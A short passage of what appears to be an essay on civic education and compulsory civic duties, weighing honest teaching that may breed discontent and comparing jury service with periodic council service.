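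Even honest teaching may cause some discontent. Chen and Yang's students became less satisfied with their government as they learned more about it, and Marta's children might too. Most people would still think it worse to keep them ignorant so that they stayed cheerful. Compulsory service is harder to justify. Many countries make people sit on juries because everyone benefits from fair trials. Serving on a council for a few weeks every ten years might be a similar burden, but people would be giving up that time to protect a choice that they, and perhaps their grandchildren, might never want to make.
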